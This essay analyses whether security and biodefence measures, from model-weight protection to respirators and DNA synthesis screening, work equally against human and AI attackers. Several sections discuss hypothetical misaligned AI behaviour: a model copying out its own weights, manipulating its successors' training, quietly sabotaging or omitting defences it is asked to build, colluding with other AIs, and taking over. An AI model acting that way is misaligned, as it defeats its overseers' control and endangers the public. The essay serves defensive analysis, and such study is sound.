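In October 2026 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, made a related argument to companies that use AI. Engineers could trace the behaviour of older software to a particular piece of code, but nobody can yet do this for advanced models, and companies are giving those models sensitive data and letting them take important actions. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) therefore recommends that companies treat models like any powerful insider. Nadella's reason is that any person or program with enough ability and access might make a serious mistake or come under an attacker's control, and he does not assume that the models are malicious.

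Companies already manage such people by establishing who each person is, giving them only the access they need and recording what they do. Nadella wants the same for models, with the controls kept outside the model. He traces this to a security principle from the 1970s that a program should not be able to bypass or alter the controls that limit what it may do. He also wants an authorised person to be able to stop any model in the middle of a task, and no model to be the only check on its own work.

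Ngo groups together human and AI attackers who mean to do harm. Nadella also includes harm caused by error. Suppose a company stops its AI agent from deleting customer records unless a manager approves. The rule works the same way whether the agent has misunderstood its instructions, an outsider has hijacked it or it has aims of its own. Google DeepMind's plan, which sorts risks by adversary, would put these cases under mistakes, misuse and misalignment respectively, so the rule would count as a safety measure in three of the plan's four areas.

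Nadella says he is setting aside the hard problem of alignment, which limits what his approach can achieve. A company can restrict a model's actions, but this doesn't stop the model from giving subtly bad advice, because giving advice is allowed. The comparison with employees is also imperfect. Nadella calls it non-negotiable that companies can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, though he adds that this reasoning isn't reliable enough to use alone. Employers can't demand the equivalent from staff, so they rely on salaries, reputations and the courts. It is unclear whether any of these would influence a model.

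### Attackers and faults in computer science

Computer scientists have long described attackers by what they can do. A common assumption in cryptography, dating from the nineteenth century, is that the enemy knows everything about a cipher except the key. In 1983 Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described an attacker who can read, block, alter and forge any message on a network but cannot break the encryption. A protocol that is secure against that attacker is also secure against a spy, a teenager or an AI system, as long as none of them can do more than the attacker Dolev and Yao described.

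Designers of fault-tolerant systems go further and group attacks with accidents. For example, several computers may hold copies of a bank balance and have to agree on every change, even when some of them fail. A machine with a crash fault stops, while one with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different machines. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan even though some may be traitors. A Byzantine fault can come from a hacker, a software bug or a damaged chip, and the other machines can respond without identifying the cause.

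The broader guarantee takes more machines. In standard consensus protocols, which have to cope with delayed messages, tolerating *f* crashed machines takes 2*f* + 1 machines. Without digital signatures, tolerating *f* Byzantine machines, which can behave arbitrarily, takes 3*f* + 1. For a single fault, this means three machines for crashes and four for arbitrary behaviour. Signatures prevent one machine from misreporting what another said, and can lower the number for Byzantine faults when there is a known limit on delays.

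If one of three machines may have stopped, the system cannot wait for all three to answer, so it acts when two agree. Any two pairs have at least one machine in common, and that machine has a record of the first decision and rejects any second one that contradicts it. But if the shared machine can send false answers, it might confirm a balance of £100 to one partner and a balance of zero to the other. With four machines, the system waits for three to agree. Any two groups of three share at least two machines, and at most one of those sends false answers, so at least one shared machine will reject a contradictory decision.

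The same reasoning gives the general formulas. A system of *n* machines can wait for only *n* − *f* answers, and two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* machines. To tolerate crashes, the overlap must contain at least one machine, so *n* must be at least 2*f* + 1. To tolerate Byzantine faults, the overlap must be larger than the number of machines that could be faulty, so *n* − 2*f* must be at least *f* + 1, which means *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1.

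The broader design needs four machines rather than three to tolerate one fault. As the number of faults to be tolerated grows, it needs close to half as many machines again as the narrower design. An operator who cannot add machines has to accept tolerating fewer faults. With seven machines, the narrower design can tolerate three crashes, but the broader one can tolerate only two faults of any kind. If nearly all faults are crashes, choosing the broader design may weaken the system against its most common problem to protect it from a rare one.

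Both guarantees also assume that no more than *f* machines fail, which is much more plausible if they fail independently. Suppose each of four machines has a 1% chance of a Byzantine fault in a given month. If the faults are independent, the chance that two or more are faulty is about 0.06%. If all four run the same software and one bug affects them all, the chance is 1%, about 17 times as high, and adding more identical machines would not reduce it.

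The same problem could arise if a company had four copies of one AI model vote on whether an action is safe. A prompt that deceived one copy might deceive them all, and if the model had acquired an unintended aim in training, every copy would have it. Nadella recommends using a variety of models, which should help, but models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, so their faults may not be independent either. He also warns that a company could end up with an opaque model inside an opaque system, watched by another opaque model.

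### RAND's security levels

Protecting model weights, the files that hold a trained model, is a practical case for treating attackers alike. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so a thief would avoid nearly all of the expense.

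RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. It then defined five security levels, each by the attackers it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making completely untargeted attempts |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate-effort attacks |
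| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable of these institutions |

Attackers differ in money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access. RAND combined all of these into one scale, on which each group of attackers can by definition do everything the groups below it can. RAND acknowledged that this was a simplification. An employee with a badge and a password may be able to do things that a foreign intelligence agency would find difficult, even though the agency can do many things that the employee cannot.

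Treating every attacker as one adversary works somewhat less well at SL3, which covers both insiders and outside criminals. RAND grouped them because defending against either requires a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. Its list for SL3 therefore includes everything needed against either group. When RAND rated how feasible each method of theft was for these attackers, it considered whichever of them was best at that method. This created a composite adversary with a syndicate's hacking skill and an employee's access. A company that prepares for this composite should be ready for both real attackers, but it pays for some protection that it might never need.

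The distinction between outsiders and insiders even affects the answer to whether model weights have ever been stolen. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly, citing reports about models from Meta and Mistral. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. These statements can both be true if passing on a model one has permission to use doesn't count as theft, though the developer would lose control of the weights either way.

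### What developers have promised

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic introduced stricter protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or similar weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the security measures were meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, basic insiders and untargeted attacks by state-sponsored groups. They were not meant to stop governments that specifically target the company, sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state.

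Anthropic distinguishes basic from sophisticated insiders by their access, not their skill. An engineer with no access to the systems that process the weights is a basic insider, however skilled, while one who can request temporary access is a sophisticated insider. A model is hard to classify this way because it runs on those systems but can't necessarily read or copy its own weights.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), written for developers of general-purpose AI, does address models directly. Companies that sign it agree to protect against insider threats, including models that copy themselves out or carry out sabotage. They also agree to send regulators an initial report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious security breach, including one where the model copied out its own weights.

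Nobody seems close to SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from leading AI companies, wants it to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is meant to protect against an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues call misaligned models a "distinct form of insider threat". They say that defences against such models overlap substantially with defences against governments, but the draft does not yet include any measures specific to misaligned AI.

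The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, includes security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 only as an industry-wide recommendation. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally, because if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its own plans include keeping protections at least as strong as those of 2025, and collecting records of all critical AI development so that AI systems can search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some other developers have made no public commitments on security.

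Anthropic therefore groups people and models together when looking for suspicious behaviour, but separates them when judging whether a system is safe. For people, it recommends that developers show that even malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. For models, it recommends evidence of a kind that background checks and password policies could not provide, showing that nobody has trained them to have dangerous goals, deliberately or by accident, or that they are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

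### A thief, an employee and the model itself

The table gives a rough judgement of how some common protections would work against three different attackers who want to copy a model's weights.

| Protection | Foreign thief | Bribed employee | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on how fast data can leave | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Second person must approve access | Helps if the thief has taken over one account | Helps | Helps if the rule also covers models |
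| Encryption of stored weights | Helps | Little help if the employee has authorised access | Little help while the model is running |
| Guards and locked data centres | Helps | Little help if the employee may enter | No help |
| Background checks on staff | Helps if the thief applies for a job | Some help | No help |
| Isolated environment for running models | Little direct help | Little direct help | Helps |

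The limit on outgoing data comes closest to working the same way wherever an attack comes from, because it depends on the size of the file. RAND estimated that the weights of leading models took up terabytes. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file would take nearly 12 days to transfer, no matter who was copying it. Anthropic had preliminary limits of this kind in 2025 and hoped eventually to make them strict enough that it would probably detect a theft before the copying finished, even if an attacker had seriously compromised its other systems.

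People can still do some things that a model can't, such as carry physical media. The standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires developers to use encrypted physical media to move large files between their most secure areas, so it also relies on vetting staff and requiring two people to be present. A rule that two people must approve each request was designed for employees. Anthropic described its version as applying to "any employee" who needs access to the weights. Such a rule would restrain a model only if the developer also required approval for the model's access.

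Encryption and guards are designed to keep out unauthorised people, not to contain a model that the developer has put in the data centre and whose weights must be usable for it to run. Background checks address human insiders, while isolated environments address models. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* lists both measures under insider threats, and someone who treated "insiders" as a single category might credit either measure with covering all of it.

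A measure that works equally well against all three attackers may still matter more against some than others. A foreign thief has to copy the weights to benefit from them, but a misaligned model might have no need to leave. Anthropic is concerned that models used widely inside AI companies could manipulate how their successors are trained, or the evidence about whether they are safe. A limit on outgoing data would do nothing about that. It could reduce the risk of theft by the same share for all three attackers and still remove a much larger share of the total risk from people than of the total risk from AI.

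The limit also works only for large files. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Some of these can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An employee could remember them, and a model could fit them into a few sentences. A developer that protects its weights well against every attacker might still lose much of its technical lead.

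### Differences that a single adversary hides

An outside thief has to break in, and each step gives the defenders a chance to notice, whereas an insider starts with access. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyses an AI lab that designs its security to resist non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders. The lab occasionally gives its model access to fairly sensitive internal resources, and that access can expand while the model is in use. The model could thus gain the kind of position that the lab's security plan leaves out when a person holds it. This would be a serious gap, since according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), leading developers admit that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders.

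Attackers also differ in how many attempts they can make. RAND's ratings describe the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND notes that the overall chance is higher if there are many. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A corrupt employee may get only one attempt before being dismissed. A model can run as thousands of copies, but the extra attempts would add little if the copies all try the same thing and fail in the same way. Anyone estimating the risk from "a capable adversary" has to assume some number of attempts, and that number probably shouldn't be the same for an employee as for a model.

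The 12 days it takes to copy a terabyte might deter a criminal who expects to be caught within hours, but a government could wait much longer. RAND reports that most advanced groups that break into networks remain there for years before anyone discovers them. A misaligned model's patience is harder to guess. It might act early because its developer could replace it within months, or it might wait because it expects its successors to share its aims.

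Some attackers can be persuaded or frightened out of attacking. An employee can go to prison and a government can face retaliation, but threats may not deter a model, or a terrorist who expects to die. Anthropic considers attackers' willingness as well as their ability in its recommendations to the industry. Under a credible, industry-wide safety regime, developers would calibrate their security to the strongest plausible attackers outside the regime. Developers inside it would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights, however capable they were.

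## Physical biodefence against human and AI attackers

Masks, clean air and similar defences against disease are the best candidates for a measure that works equally well against human and AI attackers. The earlier worked example assumed that they would be less effective against a misaligned AI, but left open whether this was because it was more capable or simply because it was an AI. A proposal called the four pillars gives good reasons to think that it doesn't matter whether the attacker is a human or an AI. A public exchange in July 2025 about whether similar defences could stop an AI from killing everyone gives some reasons to doubt this.

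### The four pillars

One way to prepare for disease is to list dangerous pathogens and develop vaccines and drugs against each. In *The four pillars*, Snyder-Beattie accepts this approach for natural outbreaks but expects it to fail against a determined attacker. Such a list would probably have left out mirror bacteria, and the Soviet weapons programme tried to make known diseases resistant to existing treatments. He therefore wants defences that work before anyone knows what the pathogen is, followed by medical treatments.

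| Pillar | What it involves | Goal | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Reusable respirators | Most critical workers have one within 24 hours | Under $500 million for 30 million respirators in the US |
| Biohardening | Air filters, ultraviolet light and disinfecting vapours | Ordinary people can convert a building within two weeks to keep out at least 99.9% of pathogens | Perhaps $5–10 million a year |
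| Early detection | Routine sequencing of whatever genetic material is present | Experts recognise any new pathogen at least a month before most people would catch it | Under $100 million a year |
| Medical countermeasures | Vaccines and drugs against the pathogen, once identified | None given | None given |

The respirators are mainly meant to gain time. Snyder-Beattie cites studies suggesting that the United States could prevent its infrastructure from collapsing by protecting 12 to 45 million people, who would keep power, water and hospitals running while everyone else stayed at home. He thinks the first three pillars might be feasible by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

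He calls those three "future-proof" because every pathogen must enter the body, and because one that causes a catastrophe must spread widely, which makes it detectable. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, he points out that there are only a few ways in, such as breathing, swallowing and broken skin. People can sterilise food, water and surfaces fairly easily, but they can't stop breathing, so he concentrates on the air. An attacker may have a nearly unlimited choice of pathogens, but all must use one of these routes. A filter catches particles whatever genes they carry, so it doesn't matter whether a terrorist, a government or an AI designed them.

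A respirator that filters out 99% of particles has a protection factor of 100. If an infected person's mask also cuts the particles they breathe out by a factor of 100, the two masks together give a factor of 10,000. Snyder-Beattie thinks this might stop a disease passing between people even in the worst theoretical case, because there is a limit to how much infectious material anyone can exhale. But mirror bacteria might come from soil or dust, and then only the wearer's own mask would help.

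People also have to take their masks off to eat and sleep. If masks reduce exposure 10,000-fold but 5% of someone's usual exposure happens while they are unmasked, their total exposure falls only about 20-fold, and a better mask would barely improve on that. The plan therefore needs clean buildings too. Finland and Switzerland have shelters for all their citizens, but these would cover only about 0.2% of the world's population. Some of the cheaper alternatives, such as improvised filters made from household insulation, still need testing.

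Early detection depends more on how fast the pathogen spreads. The plan assumes that infections double every three days and that experts notice when 0.1% of people have caught the disease. About half the population would be infected nine doublings later, after 27 days. If infections doubled twice as fast, the warning time would be about two weeks. The same pathogen would leave the same warning time whoever released it, but a more capable attacker might make one that leaves less.

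Gopal and Bradshaw's *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* had already proposed similar measures: early warning, trustworthy protective equipment, ventilation and germ-killing lights. Like RAND, Snyder-Beattie sorts biological threats without regard to who is behind them. He groups them by whether they attack human bodies, agriculture or the habitability of the planet, and attributes more than 95% of the risk to attacks on human bodies. He leaves the question of who might attack to a second essay, on prevention. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a newer RAND report that starts from attackers instead, with nine strategies aimed at various actors who could use AI to make a biological weapon.

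### Buterin's case against a clean AI victory

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

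Buterin guesses that cleaner air could reduce the spread of airborne disease 4-fold, immediate testing that prompts infected people to quarantine 3-fold, and a simple boost to the airways' immune defences 1.5-fold. Together these would reduce spread 18-fold, near the top of his range of 10 to 20. An outbreak shrinks when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects roughly 12 to 18 people per case where nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to one or less, but a 10-fold reduction would not, so his claim that even measles could no longer spread holds only towards the upper end of his range.

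The attacker's abilities affect some of these three defences more than others. Clean air works without anyone's cooperation. Quarantine works only if people receive an accurate test result, believe it and act on it, so an attacker who could tamper with the tests or spread doubt about them would weaken it. A skilled pathogen designer might also find a way around stronger immune defences. But with clean air alone, each person with measles would still infect 3 to 4.5 others.

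Buterin says that an all-out biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, and he doesn't promise a happy outcome. But he argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. He also names three preconditions: the AI must not control every local authority in charge of physical security, be able to hack everyone's defences at once, or dominate public debate so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences. All three concern the attacker's position in society and have little to do with how well a filter works.

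### Attackers that may be too capable

Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, answered the essay passage by passage in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and other researchers joined the discussion. The replies raise three separate problems: an AI might be too capable for these defences, it might control the people and machines that build them, and it might attack in some other way.

Abram Demski argued that a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would probably choose a better method than any that people can think of, so defeating the particular plan in the scenario would prove little. This is a serious doubt about the value of biodefence, but it would apply equally to a human group of the same ability, if one could exist, so it doesn't show that biodefence works differently against people and AI.

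Some designers of physical defences already try to plan for such attackers. Huie quotes the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who recommends assuming that the adversary is smarter and richer than you, has technology you can't imagine, and can study your defences once you have built them. Esvelt prefers physical barriers between people and the pathogen, because an attacker who understands a wall perfectly may still be unable to get a microbe through it.

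Snyder-Beattie made the same point to Wiblin with a thought experiment. If an attacker and a defender can each release substances into a sealed box with one person inside, the attacker probably wins. If ten people are in ten connected boxes and the attacker can infect only the first, the defender can build a wall and save most of the others. Microbes are also too small to protect themselves from heat, ultraviolet light or disinfectants. He acknowledged that microscopic robots might one day burrow through filters, but expected them to have trouble carrying enough energy and thought defenders might be able to destroy them too.

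Attackers in the next few years will probably be much less capable than this. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, argues that AI tools can help moderately skilled people modify existing viruses but can't invent entirely new ones. He therefore thinks the near-term risk resembles that from natural pandemics and older weapons programmes, and that the main defence should be the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses. If he is right, the same equipment would be useful against natural pandemics, terrorists and AIs of roughly today's abilities.

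Defenders might still run out of time. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, draw on the four pillars but warn that AI assistance for attackers could improve much faster than anyone can build physical defences. This is a good reason to start early, and it applies equally to people using AI and to an AI acting on its own.

### How many defenders each attacker requires

Even a defence that works in principle might need far more people and money than the attack. Barak (2025) argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that the damage a misaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea's weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Barak thinks humanity could similarly survive a misaligned superintelligence if defenders controlled much more AI than the attackers did.

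In the comments on the forum version of *Six thoughts on AI safety*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used mirror bacteria as a counterexample. He guessed that about 50 experts intent on causing maximum damage could in principle make the bacteria if nobody directly stopped them, and that most people would probably die. Another commenter thought this was too hard for such a group and that people would eventually find ways to counter the bacteria.

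Barak said that 5,000 experts working on defence would have a good chance against 50 attackers, a ratio of 100 to 1. Greenblatt thought it could plausibly take more than 5,000 to keep deaths below 30%, so the ratio could be well over 100. For an attack meant to kill 90% of people, he guessed that the ratio was probably more than 10 and plausibly much more than 100, at least for some period while the technology develops. Barak said he was not an expert in biology, and neither of them had a model behind these figures, so the estimates mostly show how much two informed people can disagree.

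Counting experts also makes more sense for medicines than for masks. Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that the United States spent well over $1 billion on enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, 1,000 to 10,000 times what an attacker might need to spend. A vaccine protects against one disease, whereas a mask that stops one airborne pathogen should stop the next one too. Thirty million respirators at $10 each would cost $300 million, and defenders would not have to replace them if an attacker designed a different virus. This is a large advantage against an AI that can design many pathogens quickly, and just as useful against a government laboratory.

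Barak and Greenblatt also discussed what would count as a successful defence. Barak expected killing 99% of people to be perhaps ten times as hard as killing 90%, because the last survivors are the hardest to reach. Greenblatt thought it was closer to twice as hard. He added that defeating a misaligned AI after it had killed 90% of humanity would not be much comfort, and Barak agreed.

How much biodefence appears to achieve depends heavily on how loss is measured. Suppose good defences mean that an attack kills 90% of people instead of everyone. They have removed 10% of the loss if every death counts, but all of it if only extinction counts. Someone who counts deaths might therefore prefer to spend the money on something else.

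This matters for the four pillars because mirror bacteria might also destroy crops. Snyder-Beattie cites a report by his colleague Adin Richards, which found that people could already make enough food from natural gas to keep hundreds of millions alive even if every crop vanished at once. He considers that case unrealistic, but if it happened, roughly 90% or more of the world's eight billion people would die even with that food.

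Whether the attacker is human or an AI may matter more after such a loss than before it. The survivors of a terrorist attack could try to rebuild. In Greenblatt's example, an AI starts with 0.1% of the world's resources and destroys 99.95% of its opponents. If the opponents' resources fall by the same proportion, the survivors would have only about half as much as the AI. It could then outgrow them and perhaps destroy them later. A human dictatorship with factories and an army could do something similar, but a small group of terrorists probably couldn't.

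### Defences that the attacker helps to build

Demski's other objection is a better challenge to the idea that biodefence protects against attacks regardless of who launches them. In AI 2027, AI systems do almost all advanced research and production, and the most capable ones work together. Demski pointed out that these systems would also develop any new defence. If a defence threatened their plans, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Even having hundreds of AI companies might not help much, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

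A simple way to express this is to split a defence's effect into two factors:

share of loss removed = chance that the defence is in place and working × share it removes when it is

Suppose filters prevent half the loss from an attack whenever they work. If there is an 80% chance that they are in place and working when a terrorist attacks, they reduce the expected loss by 40%. If a misaligned AI designed and installed them, the chance that they are in place and working when it attacks might be only 20%, and they would reduce the expected loss by 10%. These figures are invented, but they show how a filter that works the same way against every pathogen can protect much less against an AI than against a terrorist.

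Kokotajlo thought an AI could run many impressive defensive projects and leave out only those that would stop it, without attracting suspicion. He compared this to OpenAI, which in his view would do more to prevent concentrations of power if its leaders cared a lot about the problem. People disagree about what the company should do, so its failure to do more isn't widely seen as evidence of bad intentions.

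Tom Davidson was more hopeful. He suggested that worried employees could ask an AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI not to hold back. Davidson admitted that the company probably wouldn't go to this much trouble and that it was unclear how much the exercise would help. Respirators and air filters seem better suited to this comparison than most projects, since human experts have already recommended them and an AI could not easily omit them unnoticed.

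Lukas Finnveden questioned the comparison with OpenAI. A few non-profit groups can't make a company change course, but he thought that the US government and most of civil society together could. The employees' power over their AI systems would be closer to the power of that larger group, provided that all the employees wanted the defences. Kokotajlo accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI. He had imagined that its leaders trusted the AI and were more worried about competitors, terrorists and China. By the end, they disagreed more about whether anyone in charge would become suspicious in time than about biodefence.

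A second company could provide an independent check. Kokotajlo agreed that a rival with a trustworthy AI could prepare defences against any particular attack, including a biological one. But he expected the leading companies to merge or crush their competitors, and he feared that even a six-month lead would be decisive. Davidson replied that building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years, so a defender six months behind might still be able to respond. He saw this as a reason not to combine all advanced AI development in one project.

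Several misaligned AIs might also cooperate against humanity, which Finnveden thought likely if none of the leading systems were aligned. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't expose the others in a deal with people, who can offer contracts that courts will enforce. Finnveden favoured trying such deals but doubted that people would offer enough, or that they could tell which AI was honest once the systems were far more capable than humans. He and Davidson didn't settle the question. If Finnveden is right, buying filters from one AI company and sensors from another would be less safe than it appears.

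*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) describes a related dilemma. AI speeds up science, which makes dangerous pathogens easier to develop even if the AI refuses to help develop them. An AI could rule this out only by controlling who does biological research, but a world that depended on it so heavily would have little protection against the AI itself. Passive equipment, such as masks stored in a warehouse, avoids this trade-off because it doesn't require giving an AI power over laboratories.

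The date of manufacture therefore matters a great deal. A respirator can last 10 to 20 years in storage, so one made and tested in 2027 could still be usable in the 2040s. A misaligned AI developed in the meantime would have had no part in making it, though it might still interfere with the warehouse or the distribution. By contrast, a new vaccine has to be developed after the outbreak starts, and by then AI systems may be doing most of the research. Detection falls in between, because people could install sequencing machines now but may later rely on AI to interpret the results. Snyder-Beattie expects detection to favour defenders because it should be easier for AI to recognise a dangerous pathogen than to design one, but this helps only if the AI reports what it finds.

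Human attackers can occasionally sabotage defences too. A government planning to release a pathogen among its own people could hand out faulty masks or suppress test results. Its advantage would come from controlling the defences, as a misaligned AI's would. In practice, the objection still depends on whether the attacker is a human or an AI, because a widely trusted AI could control defences throughout the world, whereas terrorists almost never control them.

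### Switching to other weapons

An attacker who can't get past a defence may try something else. Snyder-Beattie argues against preparing for one disease at a time because a determined enemy could choose another. Physical barriers deal well with a change of pathogen but do nothing to stop bombs or drones. Buterin concedes that his arguments about biology don't cover mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized drones, though he thinks neither would give an AI a sudden, clean victory.

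Kokotajlo doubted that surviving the first attack would be enough. France might protect itself from disease and its power grid from hackers, but it would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. Finnveden pointed out that Buterin had assumed no single AI would control all the armed forces, and added that a government might buy military AI from several companies. But he doubted that police forces could resist a national military, and he worried again that the different systems would collude.

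Kokotajlo accepted that real events would probably be messier than the scenario. Another commenter, Viliam, thought that an AI would plan for that. It could make people who stored protective equipment look foolish, keep track of those who did so anyway, and use several methods of attack at once. Filters would then help little, even if they could defeat one of those methods.

Aaron Scher made a more general version of this argument in a comment under Barak's essay. He argued that defenders have to succeed against every technology that could cause an existential catastrophe, perhaps within a few years. If there were five such technologies and defenders had an independent 90% chance of stopping each, they would have only a 59% chance of stopping all five. Scher didn't think defence was impossible in principle, but he compared the problem to an asteroid approaching Earth in 1825, which people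 then could not have deflected even though later generations might.

The value of biodefence depends on how often a blocked attacker can switch to another effective attack. Suppose biodefence would prevent 10 points of expected loss if no attacker switched. If a cult had the skills for only one kind of attack, almost all of that benefit would remain. If an AI could replace eight out of ten blocked attacks with equally destructive ones, the net benefit would be only 2 points. A major government could also switch, so the difference comes mostly from the range of weapons each attacker has. But a misaligned AI may be more likely to have a wide range, because in the scenarios that worry people most, it controls factories and armies.

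Even then, blocking the biological route could help. Pathogens appeal to an attacker partly because they spread by themselves and might go unnoticed, whereas a drone war would be visible. Snyder-Beattie finds it easier to rule out a disease directly killing everyone than an AI using biological weapons as part of a takeover, or merely threatening to use them in bargaining. A population with good masks and clean buildings would be harder to blackmail with a pathogen, though the AI might have other threats.

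### Which defences are origin-neutral

The table compares human and AI attackers who are equally capable and use a pathogen.

| Defence | Same effect against both? | When the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators that people have already made and tested | Yes | The attacker controls distribution, or has devices that can get through filters |
| Simple air filters and ultraviolet lamps | Yes | The attacker makes them or can switch them off remotely |
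| Early detection | Mostly | An AI that may be misaligned interprets the results |
| Quarantine after a test | Mostly | The attacker controls the tests or public information |
| Vaccines and drugs developed during the outbreak | Yes, if people or trustworthy AI systems develop them | A misaligned AI designs or manufactures them |

The claim seems sound for respirators and simple filters against governments or AIs with up to roughly the ability of a large government weapons programme. Such an attacker may design an unfamiliar pathogen, but it must still get it into people's bodies, and it doesn't control the defenders' equipment. Mirror bacteria are a partial exception, because they might require better masks and much more clean indoor space. Snyder-Beattie now thinks existing equipment could protect a single household even against them, but it is uncertain whether anyone could protect enough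 households to keep society going.

The claim becomes much weaker for an AI that runs most of the world's research, industry or armed forces. It could neglect or sabotage the defences, or use weapons other than pathogens. No human group has ever held so much power over the people it might attack, so such an AI can't be compared with a human attacker of equal ability.

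## DNA screening, attribution and deterrence

Masks and filters protect people after somebody has released a pathogen. Other biosecurity measures are meant to prevent the release, either by keeping dangerous materials from attackers or by deterring them. How well these measures work depends much more on who the attacker is.

### Checking the order

Biologists can order DNA by post from companies that make whatever sequence they request. Many of these companies check orders first, a practice called synthesis screening. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes screening as comparing the sequence with databases of dangerous sequences and verifying who the customer is and why they want the DNA.

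The sequence check is close to origin-neutral, because the software compares strings of letters and returns the same result whoever placed the order. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made a similar point to Wiblin in January 2026. He said that an AI without a laboratory would have to order DNA from somewhere, as a terrorist group would, and would face the same screening. He was questioning some people's assumption that a superintelligent AI could produce a biological weapon more or less at will.

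In October 2025 a team including Microsoft researchers published a test of screening software in *Science*. They used AI tools to produce about 76,000 redesigned versions of 72 harmful proteins, including ricin and botulinum toxin. The physician Junaid Nabi (2026) reports in *Biodefense Blind Spot* that several screening programs, including some that major suppliers use, failed to identify the redesigned versions reliably. For certain proteins, the programs missed up to 100% of them. Updated software caught 97%.

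These designs were for toxins, which don't spread from person to person, so the study is better evidence of gaps in screening than of pandemic risk. The 97% figure also covers only one set of designs, made with the tools of the time. The researchers warned that checking sequences would not be enough alone, since future AI tools may produce proteins unlike any known ones. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* similarly calls fixed lists insufficient once novel organisms become easy to design. A filter doesn't have this weakness, because it works without identifying what it catches. A skilled human team with the same design tools would have the same advantage over screening as an AI, so the weakness depends on the attacker's ability rather than on whether the attacker is human.

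Screening also can't stop dangerous orders placed with companies that don't screen. According to Nabi, the United States encourages companies to screen but requires only recipients of federal research money to buy from companies that do. An international consortium with about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis capacity relies on voluntary cooperation that nobody verifies. Attackers can seek out suppliers that don't screen, so screening 80% of capacity could prevent much less than 80% of dangerous orders. Incomplete screening may still be worthwhile, since Moulange's think tank found that compulsory screening would justify its cost even if only the United Kingdom adopted it.

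A government weapons programme might not need an outside DNA supplier. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), recommends identity checks for people who buy machines that make DNA, and technical blocks within the machines. Moulange acknowledged that an AI working inside a pharmaceutical company might have resources more like a state's than a terrorist group's. The sequence check relies on the attacker having to buy DNA from a company that screens, which need not depend on whether the attacker is human.

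### Checking the customer

The customer check is designed to catch buyers with suspicious identities, such as those with no institution or no plausible research purpose. The Frontier Model Forum warns that stolen credentials and shell companies can defeat such checks. People already hide who they are from AI companies. Kaelber mentions five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users concealed their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins.

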